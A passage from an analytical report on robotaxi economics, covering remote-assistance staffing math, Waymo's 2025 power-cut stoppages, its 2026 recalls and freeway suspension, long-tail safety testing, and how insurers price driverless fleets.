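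Cruise's figure of 1.5 workers per car is a poor guide to what Waymo needs today. It also can't be compared directly with Waymo's ratio of 1 to 43, because it counts employees in many jobs and Waymo's ratio counts only the people on duty in one job at a given moment. A fair comparison would need Waymo's total operations staff, which the letter omits. Cruise's figure does suggest that, at the time, removing the driver had not yet removed the labour cost. A cab with one driver employs one person, and Cruise employed 1.5 per car, so any saving had to come from keeping each car on the road for longer hours.

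### Why a larger fleet needs fewer agents per car

Vogt's remark about overstaffing a small fleet has a mathematical basis. Remote assistance works like a call centre. Requests arrive at random, each occupies one agent for a while, and a request that arrives when every agent is busy waits.

Let *a* be the average number of requests in progress at once. If requests come independently of each other, the actual number at any moment fluctuates around *a* by about √a in either direction. An operator that wants few cars to wait needs enough agents for the average plus a reserve for the fluctuations. A standard rule of thumb is

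agents needed ≈ a + 1.5√a.

With this reserve, fewer than one request in ten has to wait. The average grows in proportion to the fleet, but the reserve grows only with the square root of fleet size, so a large fleet needs less reserve per car.

Suppose each car needs an agent twice an hour for 30 seconds. These are invented numbers, but they are plausible ones. In a fleet of 60 cars, an average of one request is in progress at any time (60 × 2 × 30 seconds, divided by the 3,600 seconds in an hour). The rule gives 2.5, so the operator needs three agents, who sit idle for two thirds of their shift. The same calculation for larger fleets gives:

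| Cars | Average requests in progress | Agents needed | Cars per agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 1 | 3 | 20 |
| 3,000 | 50 | 61 | 49 |
| 30,000 | 500 | 534 | 56 |

Growing a fleet from 60 cars to 3,000 more than doubles the number of cars each agent can support, but a further tenfold increase adds only seven cars per agent. The ratio cannot pass 60 cars per agent at any fleet size, because at that point every agent is busy all the time. Beyond a few thousand cars, an operator can improve the ratio much further only by making requests rarer or shorter.

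Longer requests, by contrast, increase the number of agents a fleet needs. If one request in twenty requires five minutes of remote driving, the average request lasts 43.5 seconds instead of 30, and a 3,000-car fleet needs 86 agents instead of 61. That raises staffing costs by about 40 percent.

The rule can also be used to estimate what Waymo would not tell the senator. If Waymo staffs its 3,000 cars this way, 70 agents correspond to about 58 requests in progress, so the average car has an agent's attention about 2 percent of the time, or 70 seconds an hour. The true figure could be lower if Waymo keeps a bigger reserve of agents, and higher for cars on the road if many of the 3,000 are parked. The fleet-wide figure can hardly be much higher, because 70 agents working without a pause could cover only 2.3 percent of the cars at a time.

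The ratios other operators have given roughly fit this model. Cruise said in 2023 that it had one remote assistant for every 15 to 20 driverless cars, which is about what the model gives for a small fleet. Pony.ai told investors in 2025 that it was moving towards one for every 30 by the end of that year. But China's transport ministry issued trial guidelines in late 2023 that call for at least one remote safety officer for every three fully driverless taxis. Pony.ai's target is hard to reconcile with that minimum unless cities have relaxed it or count different staff. If enforced, the minimum would make the square-root saving irrelevant. At $30 an hour and Waymo's number of trips, the remote staff would cost about $12.60 a ride, so the choice between a strict rule and a loose one can affect the cost of a ride more than the price of the car does. Wages are much lower in China, but fares are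 too.

### When every car needs help at once

The model assumes that requests from different cars are independent. A street festival, flood or power cut violates that assumption because it confronts hundreds of cars with the same problem at the same time.

If requests triple in the 3,000-car fleet with 61 agents, the cars send 18,000 requests an hour and the agents can answer only 7,320. The queue grows by nearly 180 requests a minute, and in the simple model it never stops growing. On real streets it stops only because a waiting car sends no new requests. If every car stands still until an agent answers, the system settles with about 1,220 cars moving and nearly 1,800 stopped.

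The large fleet is more vulnerable to a surge in requests than the small one. Three agents looking after 60 cars can in principle just keep up if requests triple, but 61 agents looking after 3,000 cars fall behind once requests rise by more than 22 percent. The efficiency that makes remote assistance cheap per ride comes largely from having fewer idle agents, who would otherwise handle the surge.

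In *How to Staff when Customers Arrive in Batches* (2019), Andrew Daw, Robert Hampshire and Jamol Pender studied staffing for requests that arrive in groups, with autonomous vehicles as one example. They proved that the square-root saving disappears as the groups get larger. The number of agents has to grow in direct proportion to the size of the group to keep the chance of waiting low. If a power cut sends 100 cars to the queue together, a company needs on the order of 100 agents to avoid delays.

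On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a human agent to confirm before they cross. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. The system coped at first, but from about 5 p.m. requests ran far above their usual level, agents took longer to answer, and some cars stood at intersections while they waited. At about 5:55 p.m. the company suspended its service and began to call the cars in.

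In a later filing with the state regulator, Waymo reported 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in the affected area during the peak of the power cut. The cars drove on after more than 96 percent of these stops, and staff or others retrieved them by hand after the rest. Just over 800 Waymos entered the area between noon and 11 p.m., a company spokesperson told The Voice of San Francisco, so some cars stopped more than once. Some accounts mistakenly reported 1,593 stranded cars.

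Most of those stops cost Waymo little more than a few fares, but the others burdened the city. SFCTA, the county transportation authority, reported at least 63 manual retrievals, two of them by first responders. Waymo cars delayed one ambulance for 40 minutes and got in the way of firefighters at two fires, including the one at the substation. The emergency department's dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and one employee spent 53 minutes on hold. The hotline is a second queue that people have to answer, and it filled up for the same reason as the first.

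Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, called the episode an "operational management failure" rather than a software one, according to Fortune (2025). The queue model partly supports him. The cars could mostly get through dark signals on their own, but they stopped to request confirmation. Requesting confirmation was also a design decision, though, which Waymo made early on, when its fleet was small and a few extra requests were easy to handle.

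In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, law professor Bryant Walker Smith speculated that companies also manage their queues badly when requests exceed capacity, so delays grow beyond what the shortage of agents alone would cause. Photographs showed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis. An agent who answers requests in order of arrival may spend time on a car that cannot move until somebody frees the one in front.

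Waymo could have hired more agents, but keeping enough on duty to handle a tripling would take about 169 people in the 3,000-car example instead of 61. At $30 an hour, the extra 108 would cost about $28 million a year, or $1.36 per trip, to cover an emergency that might last one evening. On-call staff would be cheaper, if they could log in quickly enough.

Instead, Waymo mainly changed the software. At a city hearing in March 2026, its director of product management, Chinmay Jain, said that Waymo can now notify the whole fleet of a regional power cut, so that cars at dark signals "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). This is much cheaper than hiring and removes the requests that caused the trouble, but it helps less in an earthquake or a flood, when cars would need help with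 different problems. City supervisors also pressed Waymo to expand its staff, but its representatives declined to say when it would.

Zoox described a third option to Senator Markey. It monitors how busy its remote staff are and, if necessary, reduces the number of robotaxis available to riders. This avoids a backlog of requests for remote help without extra hiring, but Zoox loses fares whenever it cuts service, and it has to act before cars get stuck in intersections.

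## Why do rare situations cost so much to handle?

The expensive part of handling rare situations is finding and fixing a very large number of problems, then showing that each fix works. Remote staff who answer the cars' questions are a smaller expense, costing Waymo less than a dollar a ride. When a fix fails, a few mistakes can close a whole type of road to every car in the fleet, as happened to Waymo's freeway service twice in 2026.

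### The arithmetic of the long tail

Suppose the roads can present a million kinds of situation, ranked from most to least common, and the kth kind occurs in proportion to 1/k. The second kind is then half as common as the first, and the thousandth is a thousandth as common. If engineers prepare a car for the K most common kinds, the share of events it can handle is

(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/K) ÷ (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/1,000,000).

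The bottom sum is about 14.39. The top sum grows roughly as the logarithm of K, so it gains about 2.3 every time K grows tenfold. Handling the 1,000 most common kinds therefore covers 52 percent of events, handling 10,000 covers 68 percent, and handling 100,000 covers 84 percent.

Each tenfold increase in the number of kinds of situation handled adds 16 percentage points of coverage. If every kind takes an engineer about the same amount of time, each point gained between 10,000 and 100,000 kinds takes ten times as much work as a point gained between 1,000 and 10,000. Going from 1,000 kinds to 100,000 takes a hundred times the work and only reduces failures from 48 in every hundred events to 16.

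This is an illustration, and real road data may look different. The 1/k pattern fits the frequency of words in a language fairly well, but no company has published a ranking of road situations. A steeper curve changes the result completely. If the kth kind occurs in proportion to 1/k², the common kinds make up nearly everything:

| Kinds handled | Events not covered, 1/k | Events not covered, 1/k² |
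|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 48% | 0.06% |
| 10,000 | 32% | 0.006% |
| 100,000 | 16% | 0.0005% |

On the steep curve, ten times the work removes at least 90% of the remaining failures, which is worth the effort. A company cannot easily tell which curve it is on, because the two curves differ most for events it has rarely seen.

Martin Casado and Matt Bornstein, investors at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, made an early version of this argument in *Taming the Tail* (2020). They argued that rare cases take up much of the work at AI companies, so improvements become more expensive as a product matures. They relied on what companies had told them and did not measure any company's long tail of rare cases.

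### How many miles does proof take?

A company also has to show that its cars fail rarely enough. If serious failures happen at random at a rate of r per mile, the chance of driving n miles without one is e^(−rn), which falls to about 5 percent when n reaches 3/r. A company whose cars have driven 3/r miles without a serious failure can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below r.

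In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, calculated how much test driving it would take to show that self-driving cars are safe. American drivers at the time had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so a self-driving fleet would need to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show that it was at least as safe. A test fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour, would take twelve and a half years to cover that distance. Measuring the fleet's death rate to within 20 percent would take 8.8 billion miles.

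Waymo now covers 275 million miles in about a year. Its February letter reported 4 million miles a week, which has probably grown to about 5 million, in line with its rides. Its total mileage passed 100 million in July 2025, according to a notice from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, quoted by GovTech. The company put the total at nearly 200 million in February 2026, and adding 4 to 5 million miles a week since then brings it close to 400 million.

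Those 400 million miles are still too few to show how Waymo's death rate compares with that of human drivers. The 1.09 figure counts everybody who dies in a crash, whoever caused it. By the end of 2025 Waymo's cars had been in at least two fatal crashes, and in both, another vehicle hit the Waymo. One death raises the distance needed from 275 million miles to about 435 million, and two deaths raise it to about 580 million. Injuries are much more common than deaths, so a company can measure them sooner. Potter reports Waymo's own figures of 95 percent fewer serious crashes than human drivers and 82 percent fewer crashes with injuries in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

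### Does a new release restart the count?

The calculation assumes that the same driver covered all the miles, but Waymo keeps changing its software. On the strictest view, each release is a new driver and the count restarts at zero, so no company could prove anything about deaths without freezing its software for a year and leaving known faults unfixed. On the loosest view, every mile counts forever.

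In the autumn of 2025, some Waymo cars stopped or slowed for a school bus and then drove on too early. American drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing or its stop sign extended, and stay stopped until the lights are off and the sign is pulled in. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo traced the problem to a software release of 20 August 2025, which changed how its cars predicted what other road users would do. The cars had long had features that kept them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles, and these had not caused the problem before the release. Afterward, the software could treat a car waiting behind a bus as being in the bus's way, and the car would move off.

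The miles Waymo drove before that release provided no evidence about this fault, which was also too rare to show up easily in testing. Police and schools cited Waymo for it 12 times between 25 September and 14 November, or roughly once every 2 million miles at the fleet's mileage then. The fault must have occurred more often than it was cited, but if it had occurred only once every 2 million miles, test drivers would have needed about 6 million miles for a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once, by the same rule of three.

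After a software release, a self-driving car's earlier record on deaths and injuries probably still mostly applies, because a release that changes the car's predictions leaves the brakes, the sensors and most of the driving unchanged. But a release can break a particular rare behaviour, and the miles driven before it can't rule that out. Each release therefore needs a separate check for every behaviour that matters, including a long list of rare ones.

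### Five recalls in a year

A recall, for a company that owns all its cars and updates them over the air, seldom involves a garage. It is a formal notice to NHTSA that a safety defect exists, with an account of the remedy. Since all the cars run much the same software, a recall normally covers every car the defect could affect. Waymo filed these five in the twelve months to November 2026:

| Filed | Fault | Vehicles | Remedy |
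|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Driving on while a school bus was still stopped | 3,067 | Software update |
| May 2026 | Slowing but not stopping for flooded lanes on faster roads | 3,791 | Narrower operating domain, for the time being |
| June 2026 | Driving at speed into freeway construction zones | 3,871 | Software update and changes to operations |
| November 2026 | Entering closed freeway lanes | 4,488 | No freeway trips, for the time being |
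| November 2026 | Failing to stay stopped for hand signals | 4,488 | Software update |

Waymo finished the school-bus update on 17 November 2025, eight weeks after the first known event and a month after NHTSA opened an investigation. In a letter quoted by GovTech, the Austin school district complained that the updates were not working as intended. A Waymo had driven past a stopped bus while a child who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road.

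A year later, on 9 November 2026, the regulator opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a remedy worked, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Most of the school-bus incidents came after Waymo said it had updated every car, according to Coglianese (2026), in *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. St-Pierre (2026), in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*, reports 19 violations from schools in Austin and six from Atlanta. Waymo replied that it had received no school-bus citation since March, so the later changes may have worked where the first did not.

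The flood recall began on 20 April 2026, when an empty Waymo on a road with a 40-mile-per-hour limit detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down, and kept going. The same day, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to keep its cars off faster roads when flooding was possible. It was still developing a permanent remedy when it filed NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) on 6 May.

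According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), one Waymo in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into a planned freeway construction zone on 11 April, and five more did so on 19 April. Waymo restricted its freeway driving until it had a better way of learning about closures in advance. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed lane. One passenger described sirens, swerving trucks and feeling "utterly helpless" in a post quoted in *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall* (Barmann, 2026).

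Waymo stopped its freeway service on 19 May and began sending out new software on 16 June. The company says it first returned to freeways on 25 June, but riders in some places had to wait longer. Holt (2026) reported the restart in *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* on 29 July, ten weeks after the pause began.

Despite the repair, Waymo's cars entered closed freeway lanes eight more times between 1 October and 6 November. On 6 November the company updated its software to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes, but a few days later three cars drove into lanes that cones had closed for construction, according to the recall notice as reported in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026). *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) dates these last entries to 9 November. Potter dates an incursion by three cars near Burlingame,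 apparently the same one, to 5 November, before the update. The recall notice is the better authority on the order of events.

In another incident that month, a Waymo tried to pass highway patrol cars that were deliberately slowing the traffic behind them, and briefly drove onto the shoulder. After these incidents, the California DMV barred Waymo from driverless freeway operation in the state from 11 November, under both its deployment and driverless-testing permits. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’: California DMV Restricts Waymo Freeway Operations* quotes a spokesperson who called the freeway operations "an imminent hazard to public safety" and said the new incidents came after the corrective steps that followed May.

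The order applied only within the state, but Waymo then suspended freeway rides everywhere it offered them, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin. On 19 November it filed the last two recalls. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that the hand-signal recall followed a collision in which a Waymo obeyed an officer's directions and then lost sight of the officer. Waymo had already finished the update for that recall on 6 November.

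Waymo had not resumed freeway rides by the end of November. It was still working on a remedy for closed lanes and testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel. The DMV wants proof that the cars reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards before it lifts the restriction, and it has set no date for doing so.

### Why a few mistakes stop thousands of cars

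Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from any of the autumn entries into closed lanes. In spring, its cars entered closed lanes 13 times in a little over five weeks, while the fleet drove more than 20 million miles. A taxi firm whose drivers made 13 such mistakes would discipline those drivers and keep operating. Waymo in effect has the same driver in thousands of cars, so a mistake can easily be repeated, as when seven cars passed the same cones on the same day. Neither the company nor a regulator can solve the problem by grounding a few cars, because every car in the fleet is likely to make the same mistake.

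So one rare failure stops a whole class of trips, nearly all of which would have gone well. Waymo does not publish the share of its rides that use freeways. If it were one in ten, with an average fare of $20 and every such rider going elsewhere, a pause in freeway service would cost $1 million a week in fares. A ten-week pause would cost $10 million, or about 38 cents a ride when spread over a year of 26 million rides, which is less than remote assistance costs. Freeway rides are probably longer than average, and at $40 each the cost would be about 77 cents a ride.

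The lost fares are therefore bearable on their own. But the pause also slows the remaining rides. A 12-mile trip takes 12 minutes at 60 miles per hour and 29 minutes at 25, so each car makes fewer trips. The company is also left with cars it bought for business it can no longer serve. Engineers have to drop other work, and the company has to persuade a regulator again, with a weaker record than the first time.

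A larger fleet meets rare situations more often, even if its software is no worse. At 5 million miles a week, a fleet meets a once-in-100-million-mile event every 20 weeks on average, while a fleet ten times the size meets one every two weeks. Waymo is also adding cities, where its cars keep encountering situations they have no script for, according to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026). Regulators and newspapers respond to the number of incidents, not the rate per mile. A company that wants ten times as many cars without more incidents has to cut its incident rate per mile by 90%.

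### Five ways to deal with the tail, and their bills

The quickest response is to narrow the operating domain, which Waymo did within a day of the flood incident without new software. The company gives up fares for as long as the restriction lasts, and how much it loses depends on how precisely it can define what to exclude. Excluding flood-prone fast roads in heavy rain loses a few trips on a few days, while excluding freeways loses trips all day, every day. The freeway restriction was that broad because the software could not distinguish dangerous stretches from safe ones well enough to exclude only the dangerous ones.

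Asking a human costs money in proportion to the number of requests, and it works only when the car detects a problem. Waymo said one of the two causes of the May entries was that some cars failed to recognise the construction zone. Part of the June remedy was more remote assistance for cars that have already entered a construction zone, which helps get them out but does not keep them from going in.

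Engineers can also write a rule for each situation. A single rule takes little work to write, and an engineer or a regulator can read it, but rules can conflict with each other. Among 100 rules there are 4,950 pairs that might conflict, and among 1,000 there are almost half a million. The school-bus fault was such a conflict, between staying put for a bus and keeping out of its way. So was the other cause that Waymo gave for May, when cars drove into closed lanes because the software gave too much weight to avoiding other hazards on the freeway. In both cases each aim was reasonable, but the software prioritized the wrong one.

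Simulation lets a company run the same scene thousands of times, with small changes, at a tiny fraction of the cost of driving it. It is the obvious way to check each release against past mistakes, but it is weaker at catching new ones, since somebody has to think of the situation first or build a system that generates it. Waymo has tried the second approach with a model, announced in February 2026, that produces artificial sensor data for scenes its cars have rarely or never encountered, such as a tornado or an elephant in the road. A simulated police officer also has to behave enough like a real one for the test to be useful. Waymo's school-bus update passed validation before release, but most of the incidents NHTSA is now reviewing happened afterward.

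The remaining option is to train a larger model on more driving and hope that it handles situations nobody listed. Most of the cost is for computing and data, and it comes up front. Each additional car or ride then adds little, whereas the cost of remote assistants' time grows with use. But a larger model may need a more powerful computer in each car, and proving that it is safe would still take 275 million miles, the same as for software written by engineers.

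No operator relies on just one of these approaches. In 2026, Waymo usually narrowed its operating domain, updated the software and then reopened, so it lost trip revenue and paid for engineering at the same time.

### Do large learned models flatten the tail?

The arithmetic at the start of this section assumed that engineers handle each kind of situation separately. If learning one kind of situation also teaches a system about others, the cost could fall a great deal. Many rare situations are combinations of ordinary things. A hundred basic elements, such as cones, darkness, rain, a police officer and a parked lorry, can combine in threes in 161,700 ways. A system that learned the hundred elements and how to combine them might cope with most of those scenes after seeing very few. This is the best reason to expect large models to reduce the cost of handling rare situations, but it depends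 on how well they can combine what they have learned.

Tesla has bet most heavily on learning from large amounts of driving data. Its cars use a network trained end to end, which turns camera images into steering, braking and acceleration with few hand-written rules. Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI software, argued in October 2025 that no one can write down the judgements driving requires, such as whether to drive through a large puddle or move into the oncoming lane. A network can learn such trade-offs from millions of human choices, and Tesla can collect them from far more customers' cars than any rival can. Yet Elon Musk said in January 2026 that safe driving without supervision would need about 10 billion miles of training data, because there are so many kinds of rare situations. So even by Tesla's account, scale makes these situations manageable but does not reduce their number.

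Waymo also trains large models, but it does not rely on one alone to drive. *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a model with a fast part, which combines sensor data, and a slower part built on Google's Gemini, which interprets unusual scenes such as a burning car. The car runs smaller models trained to copy the large one, and a separate layer of software checks each path before the car takes it. Waymo believes that a learned driver needs this check, and that it is easier to test if it produces intermediate outputs, such as a list of the objects around the car.

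Tiancheng Lou, Pony.ai's chief technology officer, argues that a system which imitates human drivers will not become much better than they are. Pony.ai therefore trains its driving software mainly in simulation, where it can learn from its mistakes without hurting anyone. But if the simulation lacks some odd behaviour that occurs on real streets, the software never practises handling it.

Philip Koopman, a safety expert at Carnegie Mellon, argued in *The Heavy Tail Safety Ceiling* (2018) that if surprises follow a heavy-tailed distribution, a company may never reach acceptable safety by fixing failures as it finds them on the road, because each fix removes only a tiny part of the risk. He added that a vehicle must also recognise unfamiliar situations so that it can respond safely. Today's large models generalise better than the systems of 2018, but his second point still applies because a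 neural network produces an output for every input, familiar or not. The Waymos that drove between the cones evidently did not classify the scene as unfamiliar enough to stop.

Both supporters and sceptics of learned drivers can find evidence in Waymo's record. Supporters can point out that two of the faults came from badly ordered priorities, which training on a great deal of human driving should correct. Sceptics can answer that the software already accounted for buses and cones and failed only when they appeared together with something else, so the problem was handling combinations. The autumn incidents favour the sceptics a little. Waymo rewrote its software for freeway construction in June, with ample reason to be thorough, but by October its cars were entering closed lanes again. This is weak evidence about Tesla's approach, because Waymo's filings do not make clear how much of the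 faulty behaviour came from learned components.

A better test would be the number of new kinds of failure per million miles, counted separately for each city and release. If large models reduce the long tail of rare failures, that number should fall quickly as a company adds cities; otherwise, each new city should produce its own new kinds of failure. Waymo, Tesla and Pony.ai do not publish this number.

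## What does insurance cost when no one is driving?

Insurance seems to cost less for a driverless taxi than for one with a driver. Pony.ai now pays about 40 percent of what it costs to insure a human-driven taxi, and people bring far fewer injury claims per mile against Waymo than against human drivers. But the savings on ordinary crashes are probably less than a dollar a ride, and one very large jury award could cancel a year of those savings.

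### How an insurer sets the price

An insurer starts with the number of claims it expects from a car in a year, f, and multiplies it by the average cost of a claim, s. It adds its own costs, such as staff and commission (E), and a charge for the chance that its estimate is wrong (U):

premium = f × s + E + U.

Removing the driver should make claims less frequent if the software crashes less often than people do. It may raise the average cost of a claim, because sensors are expensive to repair and because an injured person can sue a large company instead of a driver with few assets. Insurers also charge more for uncertainty at first, since they have decades of claims from human drivers and only a few years from software.

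The best public evidence on f comes from Swiss Re, a company that insures other insurers. Its joint study with Waymo found nine liability claims for property damage and two for bodily injury over 25.3 million driverless miles in San Francisco, Phoenix, Los Angeles and Austin. Jang (2026), in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, gives the reductions as 88 and 92 percent against human drivers in the same areas, which implies about 75 property claims and 25 injury claims for those drivers over the same distance. The reductions were 86 and 90 percent against people driving the newest cars, which have features such as automatic braking.

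Suppose a property claim costs $6,000 on average and an injury claim $30,000, amounts invented to give a sense of scale. The human drivers' claims would total $1.2 million, or 4.7 cents a mile, and Waymo's $114,000, or less than half a cent a mile. Waymo's cars drive about 10 miles for each paid trip, including empty miles, so the expected cost of claims per ride would fall from 47 cents to about 5. That would save 42 or 43 cents on a $20 fare, roughly half of what remote assistance costs.

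With only two injury claims, chance alone could change the result a good deal. The 95 percent confidence interval for the injury reduction runs from about 71 to 99 percent. A recent count may also still grow, because people can file injury claims long after a crash. Waymo helped produce the study, although it does not control the human claims data.

The comparison also depends on which human drivers are the baseline. Trained staff drove Waymo's cars by hand for 14.4 million miles while collecting data, and had 0.55 injury claims per million miles, compared with 1.01 for ordinary drivers. The trained drivers had only about eight claims in total, so the gap could be chance, but it is plausible that a careful professional in a good car has half as many injury claims as the average driver. The driverless cars in the later study had 0.08 injury claims per million miles, about a seventh of the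 trained drivers' rate.

### Waymo's crash record

Liability claims mostly leave out crashes that were somebody else's fault. Waymo also publishes a comparison with human drivers that counts every crash its cars were in, whoever caused it. It reports 82 percent fewer injury crashes and 95 percent fewer crashes with a serious injury or death over 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026.

The first figure rests on a large number of crashes, and Waymo breaks it down by city. The rates are injury crashes per million miles:

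| Area | Waymo | Human drivers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% |
| San Francisco | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% |
| Los Angeles | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% |
| Austin | 0.52 | 3.25 | 84% |
| Atlanta | 0.81 | 6.44 | 87% |

Waymo's rate is fairly similar everywhere, but the human rate varies more than threefold, so a city's percentage depends more on its human drivers than on Waymo. An insurer considering a new city should give more weight to the Waymo column than to the percentages.

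The human rates come from police reports and state mileage data for the counties where Waymo operates. Waymo leaves out freeways and gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most. It also raises the human injury rate, because the US road-safety regulator estimates that 32 percent of injury crashes are not reported to the police. Without that correction, the human rate would be about 2.6 per million miles instead of 3.77, and the reduction would be 74 percent instead of 82. The correction is reasonable, but it relies on a national estimate, and Waymo acknowledges that underreporting may vary by city. The comparison also does not adjust for time of day, and none of these cities gets much snow.

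Waymo researchers applied the same approach to 56.7 million miles in a peer-reviewed paper published in *Traffic Injury Prevention* in 2025. Based on the paper, Waymo reported that its cars had 96 percent fewer injury crashes at intersections and 92 percent fewer that injured pedestrians. Despite the peer review, this is still Waymo's evaluation of its own cars. The company publishes the list of crashes behind its figures, so outsiders can repeat the calculation.

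Waymo's weakest category is rear-end crashes, with 88 injury crashes in the latest data against an expected 169. Those 88 are about half of all Waymo's injury crashes. If the other car usually hit the Waymo from behind, the other driver's insurer would pay for most of them, which would help explain why liability claims fell further than crashes did.

Waymo's reported reduction in serious-injury crashes has grown with every update, from 90 percent over 127 million miles in late 2025 to 92 percent over 170 million, and then to 94 percent over 220 million in Waymo (2026). The driver's apparent improvement rests on very few events. The latest figure corresponds to about three serious crashes where human drivers would have had 58. If the human rate was about the same in each update, the earlier percentages also correspond to about three, so Waymo's total would hardly have changed while its mileage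 grew by more than 70 percent. That would be an excellent record, but part of it could be due to reporting delay, because Waymo counts a crash as serious only once it has the police report.

For insurance, the obvious comparison is with people who drive for a living, but there is much less evidence for it. In *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024), Chen and Shladover found 15.5 crashes per million miles for Uber drivers in San Francisco and 14.1 for driverless Waymos. The Waymo figure came from about 14 crashes in just under a million miles, too few to distinguish the two rates. The comparison probably favors the Uber drivers, because Waymo has to report even trivial contact. In the latest data, 41 percent of its reported collisions changed each vehicle's speed by less than one mile per hour. Waymo says no public data would support a fuller comparison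 with taxis or ride-hailing.

### Why insurers do not simply pass on the reduction

As Jang explains, insurers can't base a price on Waymo's record alone. They blend a customer's record with the average for a wider group, and give the customer's record more weight as it grows. Jang applied a standard version of this method to 648 Waymo crashes over about 116 million miles in four cities. Austin had 10.15 crashes per million miles, against 5.59 across all four cities. But Austin's record covered only 7 million miles, so it got a weight of 12 percent, and the blended estimate was 6.12. Even Phoenix's record, which covered 47 million miles, got a weight of only 46 percent.

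These are counts of all reported crashes. Liability claims are about thirteen times rarer, so an insurer working from claims has far less data.

Insurance is even harder to price in a city with no record. Jang's model compares the city's roads, population and past crashes with those of cities where Waymo already operates. For Miami, the model's 95 percent range was 0.05 to 11.3 crashes per million miles, so the top was more than 200 times the bottom. The middle estimates for Miami, Boston and Denver were all near 1, well below the rate in any city where Waymo operates, so the width of the ranges is more informative than the middle estimates. An insurer quoting a price for Miami would need a large U.

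New software creates the same difficulty because each release can change the risk, as the school-bus fault did, so old claims come from a slightly different driver. Washington (2026) reports in *IIHS Says Waymo Data Point to Lower Crash Rates in Limited Deployments* that the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an insurer-funded research body, considers Waymo's data promising but narrow. NAMIC, a trade association of insurers, wants credible loss data, including causes and repair costs, before its members price automated miles differently from human-driven ones.

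### Who pays when there is no driver?

After an ordinary crash, the injured person claims against the driver at fault and usually collects from that driver's insurer, up to the limit of the policy. California requires private drivers to carry only $30,000 of coverage for each injured person. It requires $1 million of liability coverage for a ride-hailing trip while a passenger is on board. A company that tests or deploys driverless cars in the state must show that it can pay $5 million, through insurance, a bond or its own funds.

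Without a driver, claims after a crash shift to the companies involved. A lawyer can argue that the operator ran the service carelessly, or that the developer or carmaker sold a defective product. Waymo is both operator and developer, so it has fewer companies to share the cost with. It does not publish its premiums, but with Alphabet's backing it could sensibly pay small claims itself and buy insurance only for large ones.

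A leading underwriter warned in Insurance Business' *Autonomous vehicle insurers fear nuclear verdicts despite safer roads* (2026) that fewer crashes may not mean smaller losses. A nuclear verdict is a jury award of more than $10 million. Jurors may be more willing to punish a corporation than a tired driver, and the car's sensors record what it could have detected. A recall notice can also help show that the company already knew about a fault.

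At 26 million rides a year, a single $10 million award would cost Waymo 38 cents a ride, enough to cancel nearly all of the saving on ordinary claims in the example above. In August 2025 a Florida jury ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million over a fatal crash involving Autopilot, its driver-assistance system, even though a human was at the wheel. An award that size would cost Waymo more than $9 a ride over a year.

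But human drivers also cause terrible crashes, and much more often. With about a twentieth as many serious crashes, a driverless fleet would have to pay roughly 20 times as much for each one to match the total for human drivers. Such a ratio is possible when a ride-hailing policy covers at most $1 million and a jury can award tens of millions against a large company. It would have to be typical, though, and most injury cases settle for far less than the famous verdicts.

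Germany still holds a vehicle's owner strictly liable, meaning liable without proof of fault, and has adjusted only the liability limits, according to *Liability and Safety*, by the German insurer Allianz. Allianz has an interest here, as its subsidiary Allianz Partners will help provide insurance, claims handling and safety research for Waymo in Europe, beginning with London and Munich. In *The future of safe and sustainable mobility*, Allianz argues that liability should stay with the owner, and predicts fewer but more expensive claims. Strict liability gets victims paid quickly, but it puts pressure on the software's developer only if the developer owns the vehicle or the owner's insurer recovers the money from the developer.

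### One fault in every car

Insurance works best when claims are independent. If a fleet expects 100 independent claims a year, the actual number will usually be within about 10 of that, so the insurer can set a price with some confidence.

Suppose that in one year out of ten, a faulty release adds 500 claims before anyone fixes it. The expected number of claims rises only from 100 to 150, but the typical swing around it rises from 10 to about 150, because the insurer now faces an occasional year with 600 claims. It has to hold enough money for that year, and it charges for this through U. A firm that insures 4,000 taxi drivers doesn't have this problem, because the drivers don't all start making the same mistake at once.

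A fleet-wide fault could lead to insurance claims even if no cars crash. A software update reportedly set off the outage that stopped Baidu's robotaxis in Wuhan, according to Allianz's *Autonomous mobility in the US, China, and Europe*. People stuck behind the cars could file claims, as could the operator if its policy covers lost business.

### What Pony.ai pays

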